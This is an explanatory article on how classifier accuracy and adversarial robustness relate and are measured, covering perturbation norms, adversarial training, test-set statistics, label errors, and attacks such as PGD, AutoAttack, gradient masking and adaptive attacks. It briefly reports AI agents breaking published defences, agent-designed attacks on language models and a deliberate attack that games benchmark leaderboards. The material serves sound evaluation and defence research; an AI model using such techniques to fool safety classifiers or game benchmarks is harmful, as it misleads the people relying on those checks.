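# Accuracy and adversarial robustness in classifiers: how they relate and how each is measured

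## What it means for a classifier to be accurate and to be robust

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, an email or a row of loan records, and returns one label from a fixed list. Programmers usually fit the function to examples whose labels they already know, then judge it by how often it labels new examples correctly.

A classifier can have high accuracy and still fail when its inputs are deliberately altered. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small neural network that correctly labelled 99.2% of test images of handwritten digits. They then shifted the brightness of each image's pixels by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased the network's error, and accuracy fell to 6.4%. Researchers have studied attacks of this kind since at least 2005,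 but the field became large about a decade later, after they produced pairs of images that a person could not tell apart but a network labelled differently.

Researchers now report two accuracy figures for a new robust model, one on unaltered test data and one under a standard attack (Bunzel 2026, *VanillaBench*). They disagree about how the two figures relate, and much of the disagreement depends on how accuracy and robustness are defined.

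### Data, boundaries and the best possible classifier

Theorists model data as pairs (x, y) of an input and its true label, drawn from a probability distribution called the data distribution. A classifier's clean accuracy is the probability that its label for x equals y. For photographs or loans, nobody knows the distribution, but a dataset is a sample from it. Researchers therefore estimate clean accuracy as the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

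Most two-class classifiers compute a score and return "positive" if it is above zero and "negative" if it is below. Inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary. With more classes, the boundary is where the predicted label changes. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each input falls, so an input very close to the boundary counts the same as one far from it.

The Bayes-optimal classifier assigns each input the label that is most probable given that input, and no classifier has higher clean accuracy. It can still make mistakes. For example, if 70% of applicants with identical records repay their loans, it predicts "repays" for all of them and is wrong about 30%.

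### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier give a wrong label. "Small" needs a number. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, and a norm is the ruler that measures it. Four are in common use (L0 is not a norm in the mathematician's strict sense, but the field treats it as one):

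- L0 counts how many of the input's values change, by whatever amount.
- L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

In this example, the input has four values, (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4), and the attacker has a budget of 1 under L0 or 0.2 under any of the other norms.

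| Altered input | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Within budget under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.0, 0.4) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | L0 only |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.1 | L1, L2, L∞ |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | L2, L∞ |
| (0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | L∞ only |

The choice of norm affects which changes an attack makes to an input. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) notes that L0 favours a few localised changes of any size, while L∞ favours a faint change spread evenly over the whole input. The paper also points out that some norms are not meaningful for binary features. The smallest possible change to such a feature is a flip between 0 and 1, so the L∞ distance to any altered input is 1, however many features flip.

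A value of ε can only be interpreted together with its norm. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually test with ε = 8/255 under L∞ or ε = 0.5 under L2. The L2 setting is the weaker threat, even though its ε is about sixteen times larger, because the L∞ setting lets an attacker shift all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255, which moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74.

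*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges that no distance measures perceptual similarity perfectly, and it adopts L0, L2 and L∞ largely because earlier work had used them. The budget also has to be small enough that the change doesn't alter the image's true label. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier result that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7, because an attacker who can change every pixel's value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label.

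### Trees, networks and two ways to train

A decision tree takes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, each usually comparing one feature with a threshold ("is income below 30,000?"), until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the leaf numbers from many trees to get a score, and picks the label by whether the score is above zero. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the common kinds, and their scores change in jumps as the input crosses a threshold. A neural network passes the input through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, so its score mostly changes gradually, and an attacker can compute which small change to the input will raise the error fastest.

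Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to minimise the average loss on unaltered examples. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the true label. Training uses the loss in place of the number of mistakes, which is computationally intractable to minimise directly.

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside this procedure. At each step a program alters the training inputs, within the budget, so as to raise the loss as much as it can, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem:

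min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and E is the average over the data distribution. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the worst allowed change to one input. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If ε is zero, no perturbation is allowed and the formula becomes ordinary training.

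Nobody solves the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so training programs approximate it with an attack algorithm. A poor approximation gives poor protection. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a one-step attack with a large budget, the networks overfitted to that attack's narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to a multi-step attack.

### A label that never moves can still be wrong

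The word "robust" has at least three meanings in this literature. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sort them by what they compare with the classifier's label for the altered input: the classifier's label for the original input, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the altered input.

The label a classifier gives a perturbed input can be compared with three others. The first is the label it gave the original input. If the two match under every allowed perturbation, the prediction is stable, whether or not it is correct. The second is the true label of the original input, which is used to measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call this share astuteness and use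 "robust" only for stability, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses. The third is the true label of the perturbed input. This comparison is arguably the closest to what people care about, but Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, observe that it usually cannot be made because nobody has labelled the perturbed inputs.

All three agree when the classifier labels the original input correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Otherwise they can differ greatly, as a very simple classifier shows.

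Suppose 90% of card transactions are legitimate and 10% are fraudulent, and a classifier ignores its input and always answers "legitimate". No perturbation can change its answer, so its prediction stability is perfect. Its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 90%, because it is right on the same transactions with or without an attack, but it never catches fraud. A classifier that always answers "fraudulent" is equally stable, with both accuracies at 10%. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) makes the same point with a classifier that labels every input a dog.

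Stability therefore doesn't measure correctness. Robust accuracy is a better measure, since the always-"fraudulent" classifier scores only 10% on it, but when one class dominates, a classifier can still score well by always predicting that class. This is mostly not a problem on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, so a constant answer scores only 10%.

Constant classifiers also occur in practice. When Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained very small networks with a strong attack, each network assigned every input to a single class, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate.

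On some problems, a classifier that always gives the same answer has the highest possible robust accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels every stripe correctly, so its clean accuracy is 100%. But every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has clean and robust accuracy of 50%, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) uses a similar construction to argue for a separate ideal, the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest robust accuracy attainable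 at a budget of r and may differ from the Bayes-optimal one.

The stripes example is somewhat questionable, though, because an attacker who moves an input into the next stripe also changes its true label. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels the altered input correctly, so it never makes a mistake when judged by that input's true label. The example is relevant to photographs only if photographs of different classes are sometimes as close together as inputs in neighboring stripes.

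### The identity that links the two accuracies

For any classifier and any budget, each test input falls into exactly one of these groups:

- the classifier labels it wrongly when it is unaltered;
- the classifier labels it correctly when it is unaltered, but wrongly under some allowed perturbation;
- the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed perturbation.

The share of inputs in the middle group is the boundary error. The name comes from Zhang and colleagues' two-class definition, in which these are the correctly labelled inputs that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Clean accuracy counts the middle and last groups together, and robust accuracy counts the last group alone. Subtracting gives

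robust accuracy = clean accuracy − boundary error.

Zhang and colleagues express robust error as the sum of clean error and boundary error, and they base a training method on this identity, TRADES, which penalises the two parts separately. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the same identity for any number of classes. The identity follows from counting and needs no assumption about the data or the type of model. It requires only that the allowed perturbations include no change at all, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong can never count as robust.

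RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks tested under strong attacks, provides example figures. These four networks all classify CIFAR-10 images, and the attacks on them have an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.78% |
| A 2020 defence that later attacks defeated | 93.79% | 0.26% | 93.53% |
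| A 2023 robust network | 93.69% | 63.89% | 29.80% |
| The 2024 network at the top of the list | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97% |

Clean accuracy varies by about one percentage point across the table, while boundary error ranges from 20% to almost 95%. The true boundary errors may be somewhat higher, because the robust accuracies come from attacks, which can miss perturbations that would have worked. Bunzel's averages for 98 robust networks on CIFAR-10 at this budget are 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, so even robust networks have an average boundary error of about 34%.

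The identity implies that robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because boundary error cannot be negative. A classifier that is right on 80% of unaltered inputs can therefore be right on at most 80% of them under attack.

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, but an improvement in clean accuracy can come with either a rise or a fall in robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier has clean accuracy of 90% and boundary error of 30%, and therefore robust accuracy of 60%. A new version raises clean accuracy to 95%. If boundary error grows to 40%, robust accuracy drops to 55%. If boundary error stays at 30%, robust accuracy rises to 65%, and if it shrinks to 20%, robust accuracy reaches 75%. The outcome depends on the data, model and training method, and researchers have reached incompatible conclusions about which outcome to expect.

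Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that accuracy and robustness can fundamentally conflict, because the most accurate classifier may have to rely on features that an attacker can easily change. Kantchelian and colleagues start by expecting the two to rise together, since a model that has learned its task well should change its answer only when the input changes a lot. On a third view, which draws on Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's analysis, accuracy and robustness are separate properties, and two training methods that both approach the best possible clean accuracy can still differ greatly in robust accuracy.

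## How accuracy is measured

Researchers estimate clean accuracy on a test set of labelled examples. They keep these examples out of training because a model can memorise its training data. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately trained image classifiers on the test images, and every architecture scored exactly 100%.

### The margin of error

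A different test set from the same source would give a slightly different score. If the classifier's true accuracy is p and the test set holds n independent examples, about 95% of test sets give a score within this distance of p:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 94% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.0024 and a margin of error of about 0.0047, or half a percentage point, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 93.5% to 94.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports an interval of 93.0% to 93.9% for a network that scored 93.5% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. On a new set of 2,000 images, the same network scored 85.2%, with an interval of 83.5% to 86.7%.

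The formula accounts only for chance in the choice of test images. Training also involves chance, because a network starts from random weights, so two runs of the same program produce slightly different networks. A gap of 0.2 points between two networks, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

The formula also fails for very high or very low scores. If a classifier gets 100 out of 100 examples right, the margin is zero, as if its true accuracy were certainly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) criticises the simple interval for this and considers the Wilson interval as one alternative. *CogniLoad* (2025), which introduces a reasoning benchmark for language models, writes it as

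( p + z²/2n ± z √( (p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p is now the observed score and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 100 out of 100 it gives 96.3% to 100%.

A ranking based on only a few errors can look more reliable than it is. Kantchelian and colleagues tested several models on 1,990 images of handwritten 2s and 6s and reported error rates such as 0.20% and 0.25%, which are four and five mistakes. The Wilson intervals for these rates, 0.08% to 0.52% and 0.11% to 0.59%, overlap almost completely. Because both models saw the same images, a sharper test compares them only on the images that exactly one of them got wrong. There are at most nine such images, and a five-to-four split could easily arise by chance. The test set is still large enough to show bigger differences, such as the gap between these models and the linear models in the same experiment, which had error rates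 of 1.5%, or about 30 mistakes.

### When one class is rare

Fraud and malware are rare, so a detector that always answers "legitimate" has high accuracy. If 100 of 10,000 card transactions are fraudulent, for example, this detector is 99% accurate but catches none of the fraud.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The detector is right on 9,782 transactions, so its accuracy is 97.8%. A program that never raises an alarm scores 99%. Other measures separate the two kinds of mistake:

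- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of fraudulent transactions that the detector catches: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate transactions that set off an alarm: 198 / 9,900 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 80 / 278 = 29%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class: (80% + 98%) / 2 = 89%.

Precision depends heavily on how common fraud is. If half of the 10,000 transactions were fraudulent, the same detector would raise 4,000 correct alarms and 100 false ones, and its precision would be 98%. A detector with high precision on a research dataset with equal classes could therefore still raise mostly false alarms in a bank, where fraud is rare. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on how common fraud is, because each is calculated within one class.

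Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts false alarms from 198 to 10 but also cuts the frauds caught from 80 to 55.

| | Never raises an alarm | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 89% | 77% |
| Precision | undefined | 29% | 85% |
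| Recall | 0% | 80% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 2% | 0.1% |

Accuracy is higher at the stricter threshold, but balanced accuracy is higher at the original one. Neither measure reflects what a missed fraud or a false alarm costs the bank. A common solution is to choose a false-alarm rate the staff can handle, set each detector's threshold to give that rate on data outside the test set, and then compare detection rates. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this detector catches 55% of frauds. If that is the rate the staff can handle, a rival that catches 65% at the same rate is better.

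The small-sample problem also affects rare classes in large test sets. The test set has 10,000 transactions, but recall is calculated from only 100 of them, so the Wilson interval for a recall of 80% runs from 71% to 87%.

### Wrong labels in the test set

All of these measures depend on the test labels being right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten popular datasets. They used trained models to flag examples whose given label looked improbable, then showed the flagged examples (a sample of them, for the two largest datasets) to five paid workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The figure was 0.15% for MNIST (the standard set of handwritten digits), 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.83% for ImageNet. ImageNet's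 50,000 validation photographs, in 1,000 classes, usually serve as its test set.

These figures are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts checked a random sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, they found problems with 16% of them, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. More than half of those problems were photographs that showed two classes at once, so the given label was incomplete rather than wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 photographs. They put the share of wrong labels at about 12%, which includes the 3.8% of photographs that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of all the photographs show more than one class.

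The new labels change most classifiers' overall scores only modestly. The conventionally trained ImageNet models that Volkov and colleagues tested gained between 0.05 and 1.2 points. Part of that gain must come from a more lenient scoring rule, which now gives a model credit for naming any class in the photograph.

Wrong labels account for a larger share of measured errors when classifiers are already very accurate. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to examine the 1,892 ImageNet photographs on which 66 classifiers all disagreed with the original label, and found that 61% had a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, Guo found that the given label differs from the most common of about 50 human votes for 0.8% of images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model on Bunzel's list scores 99.5%, so it disagrees with 0.5% of the labels. If the human votes are right, the model's answer must match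 a wrong label on at least 0.3% of the images.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models but almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled photographs. There, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggest that larger networks are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes. That's plausible, but their method may exaggerate the reversal. They used predictions from ResNet-50, which is related to ResNet-18, to flag the photographs and propose replacement labels, and this probably favours networks that resemble ResNet-50.

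Even in a clean dataset, a few wrong labels can make a comparison between similarly accurate classifiers unreliable. Northcutt and colleagues found 15 labelling errors among MNIST's 10,000 test images, although Kantchelian and colleagues describe the dataset as free of them. At that rate, 1,990 images would include about three wrong labels, which is a lot when the models make only four or five mistakes.

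### Using the same test set again and again

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of a project. If researchers try many models on it and keep the winner, they are partly selecting for luck. Suppose 100 models each have a true accuracy of 94% and make their mistakes independently. On 10,000 images, the highest score will typically be about 94.6%, which is outside the usual margin of error.

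Researchers have tested models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for well over a decade, so many people suspected that the published scores were inflated. Recht and colleagues checked by building new test sets, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

Reuse of the old test set is probably not the main reason models score lower on new test images. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the best network dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and the order of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues admit that reuse could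 still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that classifiers scored lower on new test images because those images were slightly harder. In its ImageNet experiment, paid workers selected the photographs that showed a given class. On the photographs that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. On photographs chosen to match the original set's selection rates, it was 11.8 points lower. The labels were correct in both cases, so a score depends a lot on how the test images are chosen.

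A study of more than a hundred Kaggle contests found little overfitting from repeated submissions, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). One explanation is that people respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, so they learn little about individual test examples. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection can weaken when a leaderboard reports many scores. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two existing models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the feedback included scores for each task, the final entry ranked first on the reused test data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials. When the feedback included only an overall score, this happened in 49% of trials.

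The two accuracy scores on a robustness leaderboard are probably too few to cause much overfitting to the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that for any small, fixed number of scores, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Their attacks on the test set were also deliberate, and they leave open how often ordinary research overfits in this way.

A more direct form of reuse is to tune a model's hyperparameters on the test set. Hyperparameters are settings that the programmer chooses, such as the size of each training step. The proper method is to choose them on a separate validation set. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of using the test set instead. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, then compared the combination that scored best on the validation set with the one that scored best on the test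 set. Tuning on the test set raised the test score by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, but by up to 2.8 points on a text task with fewer than 3,000 examples.

Tuning models on the test set inflates their measured accuracy, which distorts comparisons more when only some of the models are tuned this way. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of 40 models overtook a rival. When they tuned every model on the test set, only two changed rank. Kantchelian and colleagues tuned all their models on the 1,990 test images because they wanted the best model of each type and weren't mainly interested in comparing accuracies. Their error rates are probably a little too low, but the tuning favours no particular model by design.

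### Comparing a robust model with an ordinary one

A robust model can be less accurate than an ordinary one for reasons unrelated to robustness. To measure how robust training itself affects accuracy, an experimenter has to keep the architecture, the training data and the rest of the training recipe the same.

The measured accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks can depend considerably on which architectures are compared. Bunzel's robust CIFAR-10 networks for the L∞ budget of 8/255 are on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

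About a quarter of those robust networks also trained on extra data. If the ordinary network doesn't get the same data, the accuracy gained from the extra examples offsets some of the accuracy lost to robust training, so the loss looks smaller than it is.

A training recipe includes the length of training, the step size, any random cropping or flipping of the images, and the amount of tuning. Recipes improve over time, even for old architectures. For example, the software library torchvision offers ImageNet networks trained with an original recipe and with an improved one. Bunzel compares robust networks with the original versions, and the accuracy gap would presumably be wider against the improved ones.

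In principle, the cleanest experiment is to run the same adversarial training program with the chosen ε and with ε set to zero, repeating each run several times. In practice, settings that suit ordinary training may not suit robust training. Kantchelian and colleagues had to raise the maximum depth of their trees from 4 to 6 to bring their robust model's error rate to an acceptable level. A fair test would train the ordinary model at depth 6 too, and give both models the same number of tuning attempts on validation data. Otherwise, an effect of deeper trees could be mistaken for an effect of robust training.

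## How robustness is measured with attacks

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy by attacking a classifier and calculating the share of test inputs it still labels correctly. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images, and an attack finds perturbations within the budget that fool it on 300 of those 900. The classifier is still right on 600 images, so its measured robust accuracy is 60%. Anyone can confirm the 300 successes by running the altered images through the classifier. But a better attack might also fool it on some of the remaining 600, so its true robust accuracy is at most 60% and could be much lower. Proving that no perturbation within the budget fools the classifier requires other methods, such as exact solvers and certificates.

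### Projected gradient descent

The most common attack on neural networks is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient of the loss, a list with one number for each value in the input, which gives how quickly the loss rises as that value increases. Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss. Under an L∞ budget it works like this:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget.
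2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Raise each value by a step η if its gradient is positive, and lower it by η if its gradient is negative.
4. If any value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to exactly ε away. Keep every value in the valid range, which is 0 to 1 for pixels. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with P for the projection, each round is

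xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

An attack with a budget of 0.10 and a step of 0.06 starts from two pixels with values 0.50 and 0.20. If the loss rises as the first value increases and falls as the second increases, the first round gives 0.56 and 0.14. Another step in the same direction gives 0.62 and 0.08, and the projection brings these back to 0.60 and 0.10.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step. It needs less computation than a multi-step attack but is usually weaker, because a network's gradient changes as the input moves.

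PGD can also be weak if the step size is wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so a 1,000-step attack isn't necessarily strong.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

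- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss** chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving it restarts from the best point it has found.
- **Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss** uses a different loss and aims at particular wrong classes. It tries the nine that score highest on the original input.
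- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake.

The second loss is included because the gradient of cross-entropy can become zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the true class. The network calculates its probabilities from raw scores called logits. If three classes have logits of 10, 6 and 2, and the first is correct, p is about 98.2%. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but it brings p so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes zero.

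The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) avoids this by dividing one gap between logits by another. Its basic form is

DLR = −(true class's logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

In the example, the DLR loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, with or without the multiplication. Across 43 networks, Croce and Hein found that the loss mattered more than the step size. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.8%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0%. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 48.5%.

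AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ budget of about 8/255: Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, a 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang, and 2020 defences by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Mądry and colleagues | Wang and Zhang | Pang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
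|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the defence's authors | 47.0 | 66.9 | 31.4 | 52.4 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8 | 69.6 | 89.5 | 40.0 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, DLR | 44.3 | 29.7 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| FAB | 44.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 53.1 | 66.8 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| All four together | 44.0 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 18.5 |

No single attack was best on every network. Square Attack fooled Xiao and colleagues' network on most images, while FAB fooled it on none. On three of the networks, the four attacks together succeeded on more images than the best individual attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

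RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Bunzel lists its four tracks, each with a fixed norm and budget: CIFAR-10 with L∞ at 8/255, CIFAR-10 with L2 at 0.5, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) with L∞ at 8/255, and ImageNet with L∞ at 4/255. Because AutoAttack can miss perturbations, the leaderboard gives each network's best known accuracy alongside its AutoAttack accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

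### Attacks that need only the model's outputs

An attacker who can't see inside a model can't calculate its gradients, but may still be able to send it inputs and read the scores it returns. Square Attack uses only these scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image in AutoAttack. Such attacks also work on tree ensembles, whose scores change in jumps and so have a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

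Another approach is to attack a substitute model. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked three models that detect malicious network traffic, including the gradient-boosted tree program XGBoost. They trained a small neural network to imitate each model's predicted probabilities, ran 50 steps of PGD on this substitute, then gave the altered rows to the real model. The substitutes agreed with the real models on about 98% to 99% of unaltered rows, but they could still differ near the decision boundary. This attack may therefore miss perturbations that a more direct search would find.

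### Defences that hide their gradients

A defence can stop PGD without making the classifier any harder to fool. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient PGD relies on is zero almost everywhere. PGD fails and the classifier looks robust, but many of the adversarial images that fooled it before the rounding was added may still fool it. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Randomness and very large logits can have the same effect.

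Taghanaki and colleagues reported 64.25% robust accuracy for their 2019 MNIST defence at an L∞ budget of 0.3. When Croce and Hein re-evaluated the network, its accuracy was 30.5% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% under Square Attack, which has no access to gradients. An attack without gradients should normally do worse than one that has them, so this result is strong evidence that the network's gradients were misleading.

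This was an extreme case of a common problem. Of the 49 networks with non-random outputs that Croce and Hein tested, 48 had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points.

Several checks can reveal hidden gradients:

- Run an attack that uses only outputs. If it beats the gradient attacks, something is wrong with the gradients.
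- Compare one step with many. A multi-step attack should do at least as well as FGSM.
- Divide all the logits by a constant. The labels stay the same, so the measured robustness should too. Croce and Hein found a network on which PGD was almost useless until they did this.
- Raise the budget until the attacker can turn every image grey. Accuracy should fall to guessing or below.

An attack can pass these checks and still be too weak. A defence may include a part that no standard attack takes into account, so the tester has to design an adaptive attack, one made for that defence. To attack the rounding program, the tester can calculate gradients through a smooth function that resembles rounding, then test the resulting images on the real system. If a defence also has a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, the attack has to get past the detector and fool the classifier.

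When a defence is randomised, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD, and the measured robust accuracy of one network with such a defence fell from the 52.8% reported in its original paper to 26.3%.

Adaptive attacks take expert work, and researchers have started to automate it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that later analysis has shown that more than thirty published defences are ineffective, and that hidden gradients are the most common reason for false claims of robustness. They gave AI agents the code for 51 published defences and asked them to get each one running, make it differentiable so that it has usable gradients, try FGSM, and then extend it to a multi-step attack. They counted an attack as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its original level.

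The best single agent got 31 of the defences running and made 22 differentiable, but broke only 11. In the conference version later that year, Carlini and colleagues reported that several agents together broke 37% of the defences, and 87% of a set of simplified defences written as teaching exercises.

An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works. In the earlier version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of the software library TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that release. Agents have since begun to design new attack algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) reports agent-designed algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing attacks on language models, and proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for a defence.

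### Converting attack success into robust accuracy

Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs on which the attack fools the model. Inputs that the model already gets wrong don't count. The conversion is

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A model with 99% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 0.99 × 0.60 = 59.4%. A model with 90% clean accuracy and a 30% attack success rate has a higher robust accuracy, 0.90 × 0.70 = 63%, despite its lower clean accuracy. But a lower attack success rate doesn't always mean higher robust accuracy. A third model with 80% clean accuracy and a 28% attack success rate has the lowest attack success rate of the three but also the lowest robust accuracy, 0.80 × 0.72 = 57.6%.

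Readers also need to check which inputs a paper counts in its attack success rate. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 inputs correctly, and an attack fools it on 30 of those. A paper that divides by the 60 correctly labeled inputs would report a success rate of 50%. One that divides by all 100 inputs would report 30%, or 70% if it also counts the 40 original mistakes as successes. Nassiri and colleagues use the first method, attacking only rows that the model had classified correctly.

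### When every model scores zero

If an attack's budget is large enough, the attack fools every model on nearly every input. The scores are then all near zero and can't be used to rank the models, a problem statisticians call a floor effect.

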